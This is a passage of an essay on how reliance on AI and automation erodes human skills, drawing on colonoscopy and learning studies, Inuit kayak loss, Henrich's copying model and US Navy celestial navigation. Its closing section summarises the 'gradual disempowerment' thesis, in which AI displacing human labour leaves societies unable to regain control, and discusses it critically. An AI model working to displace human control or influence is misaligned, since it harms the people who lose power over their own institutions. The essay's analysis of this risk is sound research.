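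One aviation experiment comes close to that situation. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) had ten crews of two fly a simulated A330 across the Atlantic. The aircraft's fuel system normally runs automatically, but the automation failed while fuel was leaking at 1.5 kilograms a second. The failure obscured the leak, so the crews had to work out where the fuel was going while they could still reach an airport.

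Crews did better when they knew how the fuel system worked, understood the diagnostic procedures and trusted the automation appropriately. The study was small and only compared crews with one another, so it cannot show that teaching these things would have improved the weaker crews. Its findings are consistent with the Hull experiment on cabin air, in which people who understood the system also did better.

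## People who worked with AI and then without it

Nobody had tested the 747 pilots before they began to rely on computers, so it is hard to tell how much navigation skill they lost. Several recent studies avoid this problem by measuring people's unaided work before they used AI, or by comparing them with people who never had it. The AI in these studies also does work that an autopilot does not, such as spotting a growth in a video image or writing a program, so it is more like software that would find and explain faults in a habitat.

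### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A widely used measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

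*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

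This is direct evidence that experts may lose an old skill after using AI, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The clinics' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have missed more. He also questioned whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and raised the possibility that they had only changed their habits.

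The doctors' results with the AI switched on add to these doubts. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, also below the original unaided rate, even though randomised trials have found that such AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become less careful even when using the AI, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. Budzyń and colleagues suspect over-reliance on the AI. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefits, because the doctors working without it may have lost skill by using it at other times.

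Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argued that doctors who use AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmful only if they can no longer manage without AI. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

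The Polish doctors were already getting a lot of unaided practice, because they did 47 per cent of their examinations in the second period without AI. If their skill really declined, that much practice did not prevent it. If they had only become less attentive, a habitat's residents might do the same on days when they ran the air supply by hand but expected the software to be back the next day.

### No decline in Norway or Japan

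*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial counted examinations that found a polyp at least five millimetres across, so the percentages below can be compared within each column but not between the two countries.

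| | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% (on days between AI use) | 27.2% (after its removal) | 36.3% (after its removal) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

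The result for the experienced doctors is more certain. After using AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that range, so the Norwegian trial was probably large enough to detect a decline of that size.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If they are right, people recover with practice, but a manual takeover depends on how well people perform in their first hours without help. The experienced Norwegians did an average of about 170 examinations each in the last phase, so their overall results could hide a poor first week.

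AI also did not help them find more polyps, so they may not have come to rely on it. The same contrast appeared with Daphne-AT, which helped students but made no clear difference to trained crews.

A Japanese hospital put AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations and found no decline in adenoma detection in the rooms without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived continued to improve. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and did not assign them at random. The study's result weakens the idea that the Polish doctors got worse because they switched between aided and unaided work, since doctors in Japan seem to have switched too.

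The Japanese result may be less reassuring about the AI itself. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors in the rooms without AI had found invasive cancer more than twice as often. It suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. That would be a problem with using the AI rather than a loss of skill. It is still a reason not to judge operators by one overall score, because a crew could catch more small faults than before and still miss more of the dangerous ones.

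The Polish decline is therefore a plausible warning, but two longer studies did not reproduce it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

### Giving up sooner

Someone may keep a skill but be less willing to use it. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Participants worked through fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each fraction problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer immediately. After roughly ten minutes, the experimenters removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems.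 Participants could skip any problem.

| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably overestimated the harm. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they instead excluded people based on a test taken without AI at the start. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

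Part of the remaining gap reflects missed practice, because the comparison group had worked through 11 more problems by hand. But how people used the AI also seems to have mattered. In the repeated experiment, 61 per cent of those who had the AI said they mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems, 11 percentage points below their own score on the starting test. People who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the answer-seekers may already have been less motivated, although their starting scores were similar.

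Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. They mention a 2025 study by Barcaui in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework.

The stakes in the experiment were also very low. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip problems without penalty. Residents whose air was failing would have a strong reason to keep trying, but a routine drill, or a check of a gauge that has been normal for years, is more like the experiment. If people used to instant answers put less effort into such tasks, they could slowly lose skills they would need in an emergency.

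### Learning a new tool with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new skill. They asked 52 software developers who could program in Python but were new to Trio to complete two short tasks with it. Trio is a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half the developers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

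Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, reports that people who had used AI scored an average of 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, not a significant difference. Some of them spent much of the time they could have saved writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the work most like diagnosing a fault.

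Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and concluded that the developers without AI had learned by making errors and fixing them themselves. Among those with AI, scores varied widely:

- People who handed the whole task to the AI were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 per cent.
- People who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent.
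- People who had the AI write code and then asked questions until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent.

The researchers identified six such patterns among only 26 people, so each average comes from a handful of developers. The developers also chose their own approach, and the most curious might have scored well anyway. Still, those who repeatedly asked the AI for fixes scored poorly, which is a useful warning because they dealt with errors throughout the session but left the diagnosis to the AI.

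The skill here was never learned. Newcomers to a habitat that AI already runs could likewise complete every task and have a good work record without learning how the system works. Shen and Tamkin also cite experiments in which people wrote better or did more advanced data analysis with AI, but lost that advantage when they worked without it.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes another danger, "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that looks sound. It cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence stopped matching their accuracy. A community that learned its emergency procedures from the AI that ran its air supply could repeat the AI's mistakes after taking over from it.

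### A chatbot and a tutor

The strongest evidence that an AI tool's design matters comes from a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the same AI model. The trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practised with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a tutor version. The tutor used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

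*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that students who used the chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on practice work than the textbook group, and those who used the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, which had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

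The tutor prevented the harm, but its users' large advantage in practice disappeared in the exam. If a habitat's managers judged their crew only by how well it handled faults with the AI's help, they could mistake the AI's ability for the crew's.

People can also learn from AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those without help. Their gains were not significantly different from those of people who received help written by human tutors.

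### Support agents during an outage

The best evidence that workers keep what they learn from AI comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI to suggest replies during live conversations. According to Tsipursky, agents with the AI resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

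The researchers looked at AI outages to find out whether the agents had learned anything. Agents who had used the AI kept some of their improvement during these outages. The less experienced ones also seem to have picked up stronger colleagues' ways of communicating, which the AI's suggestions reflected.

An outage is a good test of takeover because it shows how people perform when they lose the help without time to prepare. However, it is not a randomised test, and all the agents worked for one company. They also practised the skill being tested many times a day, as they read each suggestion, decided whether to send it, and saw how the customer reacted. Residents whose AI reported a serious fault twice a year would get far less feedback.

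### Letting people do the thinking

People seem to keep or gain skill when they still have to work something out and can see whether they were right. The support agents and the developers who questioned the code they received did both, while the students who copied answers from the chatbot did neither. This also fits the AutoCAMS experiment, in which students kept their diagnostic skill while they continued to check the aid's diagnoses.

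The explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from people who chose how they used AI. Of these studies, only the one in Turkey randomly assigned people to a more or less helpful version. Even there, the tutor differed from the chatbot in two ways, since it had teachers' material and was instructed to give hints. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes Mori as saying that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

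A habitat's AI could also give hints instead of a diagnosis during drills, but in a real leak with ten minutes of reserve time, it should give the answer at once. Residents could study the fault afterwards, much as the developers with the highest scores got their code first and questioned it later. That would take an hour or two after each incident, which adds up to little time when serious faults are rare.

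Hints work only if someone has checked the right answer in advance, as the Turkish teachers could for school mathematics. Engineers could do the same for known faults in a pump or a carbon dioxide remover. For a new fault, a resident would have no checked answer to compare with the AI's, and would have to test the AI's explanation against the equipment.

### From minutes and months to years

Skill loss could be larger or smaller in life support than in these tasks. The Polish and Japanese doctors still did many examinations unaided, whereas residents of a fully automated habitat might go years without diagnosing anything, so the colonoscopy studies may understate what they would lose. But finding a growth on a moving image takes constant attention, and a small lapse lowers the detection rate. Many life support faults trigger an alarm and leave hours or days to respond, so a slightly less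 attentive person could still correct them in time.

Lenharo describes a case of much longer exposure, though to automated software rather than AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had used the software for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. One group of accountants cannot establish how common this is or how fast the forgetting happened, but their situation is closer to that of a long-established settlement than ten minutes of fraction problems is.

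The randomised experiments therefore give good evidence that certain ways of using AI reduce learning, but they do not give a reliable figure for the loss after years. Multiplying the six-point gap from one short session by the number of sessions in a year would be wrong, because the effect might build up, level off or disappear overnight.

A settlement could try to measure the loss among its own residents, but small numbers would make this difficult. Suppose people succeed at a task with probability p at first and q later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, researchers need about

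n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

independent attempts in each period. For a decline as large as the one in Poland, n is about 820. At the space station's average rate of 1.7 urgent faults a year, a crew would wait nearly five centuries to collect that many.

Regular drills would help the settlement detect skill loss. If eight residents each did one a month, they would complete 96 in a year, just enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 90 per cent one year to 75 per cent the next. A smaller decline could easily go unnoticed. The settlement would learn more by recording how long each person took and which readings they checked, which can show a decline while everyone is still passing.

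## Small communities that lost tools and techniques

A settlement can drill its residents every month and still lose a skill if the people who know it die or leave without teaching anyone. Psychologists cannot run experiments that last for generations, so evidence about this kind of loss comes mainly from history, archaeology and mathematical models. Isolated communities have lost techniques they needed, and some recovered them only because people elsewhere still knew them.

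### Kayaks in north-west Greenland

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, live in the far north-west of Greenland. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes spent winters with them in 1853 and 1861 and reported that they had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnel that keeps heat in. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) write in *The cultural niche* that without these tools the Inughuit could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught fish inefficiently although the local streams were full of char.

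According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s had apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, leisters and bows. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they lost the finished tools too. They remembered the tools but could not work out how to make them.

Migrants from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, brought the knowledge back. Mary-Rousselière tells their story in *Merqusâq (Ca. 1850-1916)* through the life of a man who made the journey as a child. More than forty people had fled north from a blood feud. In 1853 a British explorer told them he had seen Inuit on the Greenland shore, and their leader, Qitlaq, became determined to find these people. Most of the group lost faith and turned back. The others crossed to Greenland in about 1862, met the Inughuit the following year and lived with them for several years. Qitlaq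 later set out for home with about twenty followers, of whom only five survived to return to Greenland.

By then the Inughuit had the kayak and the bow again. Boyd and colleagues report that the Inughuit adopted the tools immediately and that their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Their kayaks around 1900 resembled the large, wide ones of Baffin Island rather than the slender West Greenland type, which is good evidence that they had learned from the migrants. Over the next half century, their kayaks became more like the West Greenland type again.

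### When did they lose them?

It is uncertain when people in north-west Greenland lost the kayak. In 1921 the explorer Lauge Koch found the remains of one at Morris Bay. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) reports surprisingly recent radiocarbon dates and argues that people in the region used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. A follow-up, *The Morris Bay Kayak* (Walls, Knudsen and Larsen, 2016), still puts the apparent loss before the nineteenth century. If this date is right, an epidemic in the 1820s came too late to cause the loss.

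A dog sled that the British explorer John Ross obtained from the Inughuit in 1818 also suggests that their troubles began earlier. Vitale and Grønnow (2024), in *Of Skin and Bones*, counted 89 pieces of bone, antler and ivory in it, lashed together with sealskin, and only three small pieces of wood. The maker had reused parts of older sleds and probably the head of a digging tool. Vitale and Grønnow conclude that by 1818 the Inughuit had been cut off from trade, and probably from other Inuit, for at least a few decades.

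The Inughuit were so short of wood that they might have stopped building kayaks for lack of material. Whalers began trading wood to them after Ross's visit, which may partly explain why the migrants' skills caught on so readily in the 1860s. But a shortage of wood cannot explain the missing entrance tunnels, because those are made of snow.

LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, say the Inughuit had lost the tools "some generations back", probably because of a massive epidemic. An epidemic before 1800 would fit the archaeology better than one in the 1820s. In either case, people who knew these tools existed and would have benefited from them went without them for decades.

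### Henrich's model of imperfect copying

A community can lose a skill suddenly if an epidemic kills everyone who could teach it. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of a slower loss, in which every generation has teachers but copies them imperfectly.

Suppose N learners try to copy the most skilled person in their community. Most do worse than the teacher. The most common result falls short by an amount a, and b measures how widely results vary. A few learners may match or beat the teacher through talent, luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best learner. The skill therefore survives if the best of the N results is, on average, at least as good as the teacher's.

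Average skill changes in each generation by

−a + b × (0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is what the community regains by having N results to choose from. The natural logarithm, ln N, grows slowly. Each doubling of N adds 0.69 to it, so going from 50 learners to 100 helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The 0.577 comes from the curve that Henrich assumed for the results, whose long tail of unusually good results pulls the average slightly above the most common value.

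A community just holds a skill when the change is zero. Then a = b × (0.577 + ln N), and solving for N gives

N = e^(a/b − 0.577).

The ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to pass on. A skill with a ratio of 5 needs about 83 learners, and one with a ratio of 7 needs about 616. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

| Learners | Hardest skill they can hold (a/b) | Learners who match or beat the teacher at that difficulty |
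|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | about 1 in 8 |
| 8 | 2.7 | about 1 in 15 |
| 50 | 4.5 | about 1 in 90 |
| 83 | 5.0 | about 1 in 150 |
| 616 | 7.0 | about 1 in 1,100 |

The last column follows from the same curve. If only one learner in 150 can match the teacher, a community with 83 learners will produce one in about 43 per cent of generations, and the gains in those generations make up for the losses in the others. A community with 50 learners produces one less often, so its best work slowly declines.

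The same community can therefore improve its simple skills while its complex ones decline, as the textbook chapter *Demography* explains. Small groups can also lose a technique by chance. *Demography and cultural gain / loss*, a tutorial that rebuilds the model, treats this as a separate effect. Small groups also have fewer inventors to replace what they lose, as *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* points out.

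N is the number of learners, not residents. In a settlement of 50, perhaps four people would learn to run the air plant by hand, which puts the settlement in the first row of the table. But a and b are hard to measure for any real technique, so planners cannot use the model to set a minimum crew size. With 50 learners and a ratio of 5, skill falls by only about half of b per generation, so suddenly losing its teachers is probably a greater danger to a young settlement than this gradual decline.

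### Was Tasmania a case of it?

Henrich developed the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Several thousand years later, bone tools and fish bones disappear from the island's archaeological sites. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much smaller toolkit than people on the mainland. In Henrich's account, isolation reduced the number of people they could learn from, so their most complex techniques decayed.

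Critics say that the record does not fit the model, which predicts that the hardest skills will be lost first, because a sharpened bone point is not difficult to make. If Tasmania had 4,000 learners, they could have kept any skill in which at least one learner in about 7,000 matched the teacher, and bone points were surely easier than that. Henrich's supporters can answer that only some islanders would have learned each craft, and that the islanders lived in scattered bands. Critics also point out that people on the mainland may have invented some of their tools after the seas rose, in which case Tasmanians never had those tools to lose.

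Tasmanians may also have given up some techniques for good reasons. They may have stopped fishing because seals and other game provide more fat than fish. If they used bone points to sew skin clothing, they would have needed fewer of them as the climate warmed. They also seem to have started using bark canoes to reach offshore islands during the period of supposed decline, and they lived successfully in Tasmania for thousands of years.

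The Inughuit case is harder to explain as a sensible choice, because they took the tools up again as soon as someone showed them how. Nobody offered the Tasmanians a comparable chance before colonisation, so it is hard to tell whether they had lost the ability to fish or chosen to stop. A habitat's managers could face the same uncertainty if residents no longer regulate the air by hand. The residents may have sensibly left the task to a better system, or they may no longer be able to do it, and the managers could find out only by having them try.

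Comparisons between societies have not settled whether population size affects how many tools a group uses or how complex they are. Among recent hunter-gatherers, population size has mostly been a poor predictor of both, and climate and the risk of running out of food usually predict them better. Supporters of the population explanation reply that neighbouring groups learn from one another, so a census of one group misses some of the people its members learn from. This is less of a problem on islands, and Kline and Boyd found in 2010 that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, though they compared only ten societies.

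### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary group size directly, though they use volunteers in place of successive generations. In 2013, Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game in which they built a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups preserved the designs better and improved them more often.

The following year, Muthukrishna and colleagues studied loss more directly by training people to tie a set of difficult knots, then having them pass the skill down a chain of learners. Skill declined along the chain, but less when each learner could learn from five people than when each had only one teacher.

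Having more teachers does not always help. In a 2019 experiment by Fay and colleagues, 543 people folded paper planes, and most of them could first examine planes by one, two or four people from the previous round. Flight distance improved over the rounds for those who saw one person's planes, but not for those who saw planes by two or four people. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one person's planes. The experimenters suspected that seeing several designs at once had overloaded people's memory and led some to copy the worst. Henrich's model assumes that learners can recognise and copy the best example, which is harder when a good result looks much like a poor one.

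Together, the experiments make it plausible that small groups lose difficult skills faster, but they do not support any particular group size as a threshold. For an isolated settlement, the number of teachers is probably more useful to track than the total population.

### Skills that one or two people hold

The arithmetic of losing a teacher is simpler than Henrich's. If k people know a skill and each has a chance d of dying, leaving or becoming unable to teach within a year, the chance that all of them go in the same year is

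P = d^k,

provided that their fates are unrelated. Take d as 5 per cent. A settlement with one expert has a 64 per cent chance of losing that person within 20 years. With two experts, and a replacement trained within a year whenever one goes, the chance of losing both at once over the same period is about 5 per cent. With three it is about a quarter of 1 per cent.

Experts are often exposed to the same dangers, though. The reported Inughuit epidemic killed mainly older people, who knew the most. People who understand a machine also tend to be near it when it fails, as the chief of Vostok's power plant was in 1982. A second expert would therefore protect a settlement better if they worked in a different building from the first and, preferably, belonged to a different generation.

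The Inuvialuit of Canada's western Arctic nearly lost their technique for sewing skin kayak covers. Women traditionally sewed the covers, passing the needle only halfway through the hide to keep the seam watertight. Up Here, a magazine about northern Canada, reports that many women still sewed clothing but that people thought this stitch had been forgotten. Two elderly women still remembered it, one for sealskin and the other for the much thinner caribou skin, and they taught it to a kayak builder named Nasogaluak before they died.

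People who sewed clothing had a closely related skill but still could not make the seam. A settlement's list of people who can "do plumbing" could be misleading in the same way if none of them had ever opened the water recycler.

### Manuals, recordings and simulators

Unlike the Inughuit, a modern community can write its techniques down. In Henrich's model, good instructions reduce a, the loss in copying. If they halved a for a skill with an a-to-b ratio of 7 and changed nothing else, the number of learners needed would drop from 616 to 19. But standard instructions may also reduce b by making everyone's results more alike. If both halved, the community would still need 616 learners, although with fewer than that its skill would decline half as fast as before.

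A good film of an expert also lets each generation learn from the same person, which the model leaves out. Henrich assumes that each generation copies the best person alive, so losses add up. People who learn from the film may never equal the expert, but they do not have to start from their parents' mistakes.

Recording a technique works only if the record includes the details that matter. *The cultural evolution of technology* estimates that an instruction manual for Inuit technology would run to hundreds of pages. For winter boots alone, Boyd and colleagues explain, a seamstress had to clean, scrape, shred and twist sinew into thread, then sew a double stitch with a needle that made holes narrower than the thread. They add that people often do not understand why their own techniques work. An expert who does not know which details matter may leave out an essential one.

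They also describe Sir John Franklin's British expedition, which became trapped in ice off King William Island, in Arctic Canada, in 1846. The ships carried an extensive library and three years' food, but all the men died of starvation and scurvy in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a millennium. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and survived, having learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. This is good evidence for learning from local people, but a weak test of manuals, because Franklin's library presumably didn't explain Netsilik techniques.

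A written guide is most useful to people who already know the basics. The cabin-air trainees in Hull did well with a fault-finding guide after eight months, but they had all trained on the system first. A simulator can correct a user's misunderstanding, which a text cannot, but only for the faults its designers included and only while it matches the real equipment. If an AI repairs and modifies a habitat for thirty years, the original manual and simulator may no longer match it. Residents could check for this every year or two by having someone who has never done a job try it from the manual.

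### The US Navy stops teaching the stars

The US Navy deliberately gave up celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the angle of the sun, moon, planets or stars above the horizon. By 1995 the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) could do this far more precisely.

The Naval Academy at Annapolis dropped its required course in celestial navigation in 1998, after more than a century, and the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. The two may describe different steps, because the newspaper quotes a June 1998 report on the end of the course. The Navy had already removed incentives to keep the skill in the mid-1990s,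 when it stopped inspecting ships for it and dropped it from the exams for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help to navigate (Naval Today, *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*).

The Navy restored celestial navigation training for ship navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, largely because of concern about cyberattacks and GPS failures. Academy students got only three hours within a broader navigation course, with slides, homework and tests based on a standard textbook. They learned the theory but not how to use a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator. Officers at the Navy's school in Newport, Rhode Island, got 26 hours, including sextant practice. A school could therefore meet a requirement to teach celestial navigation without having its students take a star sight.

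Many officers had never been trained in celestial navigation, and others had forgotten it. On the amphibious ship USS Bonhomme Richard, only one quartermaster, James Fox, had learned it in a classroom, in the early 1990s, and he had been teaching the others on the job. Harts, who commanded the destroyer USS Benfold, admits in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* that he was too out of practice to teach it. In 2016 he asked four visiting students from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, to work with his quartermasters. Together they took the ship 1,341 miles from Japan to Guam without GPS, staying within four miles of their track.

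### Five days without GPS

In the most demanding test, in February 2022, the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025), who planned and led the voyage, describe it in *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation*. The bridge team used paper charts and sextants and no electrical navigation equipment. Staff in a control room elsewhere on the ship kept GPS on and would have warned the navigator if the ship had strayed more than ten miles from the planned track.

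The ship ended the first day five miles off track. After that it stayed within two miles, and by the time it reached San Diego the team was plotting its position to within one mile of the track. Clouds twice left the crew without a fix for more than 15 hours. When they changed course after an evening sighting, they usually had to wait about 12 hours to find out whether they were right.

The crew had prepared on two earlier ocean crossings by plotting their position by hand and comparing it with the GPS reading. Residents of a habitat could practice the same way while its automatic controllers are working, by estimating the next adjustment to the air supply by hand and comparing their estimate with the controllers' output. This would require few resources and carry almost no risk, but it would work only for tasks in which the automatic output is reliable.

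Navigating manually kept O'Donnell and Chlaupek each on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the calculations alone took three to four hours. Two people could keep that up for five days, but a settlement running its air supply by hand for months would need several teams and a manager willing to allow the practice. Chlaupek, who was then Lieutenant Commander Stanton, said in the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* that most captains would have considered the voyage too risky.

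Restoring training in celestial navigation did not make it routine practice. Since 2015 the Navy has required every ship to complete a daily exercise in it, but when O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the navigators' course whether they had ever done one, fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that celestial navigation was the first thing they dropped when paperwork piled up. The students may not represent the whole fleet, but they were the people most likely to have done the exercise.

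The Navy has since increased the training. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the course grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and that ships must now practise celestial navigation whenever they cross open ocean. O'Donnell says in the same piece that students who learn the manual methods first are more likely to notice when a display looks wrong. If so, manual practice also helps people catch an automated system's errors while it is still running.

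### People who had kept the skill

The Inughuit and the US Navy both relearned lost skills from people who still used them for their own purposes. The Baffin Island migrants hunted from kayaks, and the Merchant Marine Academy required its students to master the sextant. One of its instructors, Timothy Tisch, shared teaching materials with the Naval Academy when it rebuilt its lessons. The Naval Academy still had its sextants and a textbook, so it needed less help than the Inughuit, who had to learn to make the tools as well as use them.

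People who preserve a skill only out of enthusiasm are a less dependable reserve. In the early 1980s Terry Carraway, a retired naval captain, set up a foundation to keep celestial navigation alive. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak, but it disbanded in 2002. Carraway told the Los Angeles Times that "the old celestial navigators all passed away."

An isolated settlement might have no neighbour to ask, or its neighbours might depend on the same software. It could preserve manual skills by having a few residents run one small greenhouse or water plant by hand as their ordinary job and teach apprentices there. They would then need the skills every day, as the Baffin hunters did. Otherwise, the settlement would have roughly one working lifetime to resume training while someone who had learned the skills was still working. Fox could still teach the Bonhomme Richard's crew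 because he had trained in 1991 and was still in the Navy about 25 years later.

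## From one habitat to a whole society

The US Navy let most of its skill at celestial navigation lapse, but its commanders could still order the fleet to learn it again. Some writers fear what they call gradual disempowerment, in which whole societies could lose both a skill and the power to bring it back.

### Societies that need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to break down if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

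In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, most of the money now paid for labour would go elsewhere.

Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. A government that got most of its taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would have less reason to do either. Ideas have also depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going.

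This can happen without any AI rebelling, because companies and governments replace people with AI to keep up with competitors that are doing the same. Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little influence. In the worst, they cannot get land, energy or food, and humanity might die out.

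The thesis is a forecast, supported mostly by historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue and are often less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build while a government still depends on its citizens may survive after that dependence ends.

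*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress has not stopped so far, but skill loss does not depend on it, because people can forget how to do a task while using software that never improves.

### Where skill loss fits in

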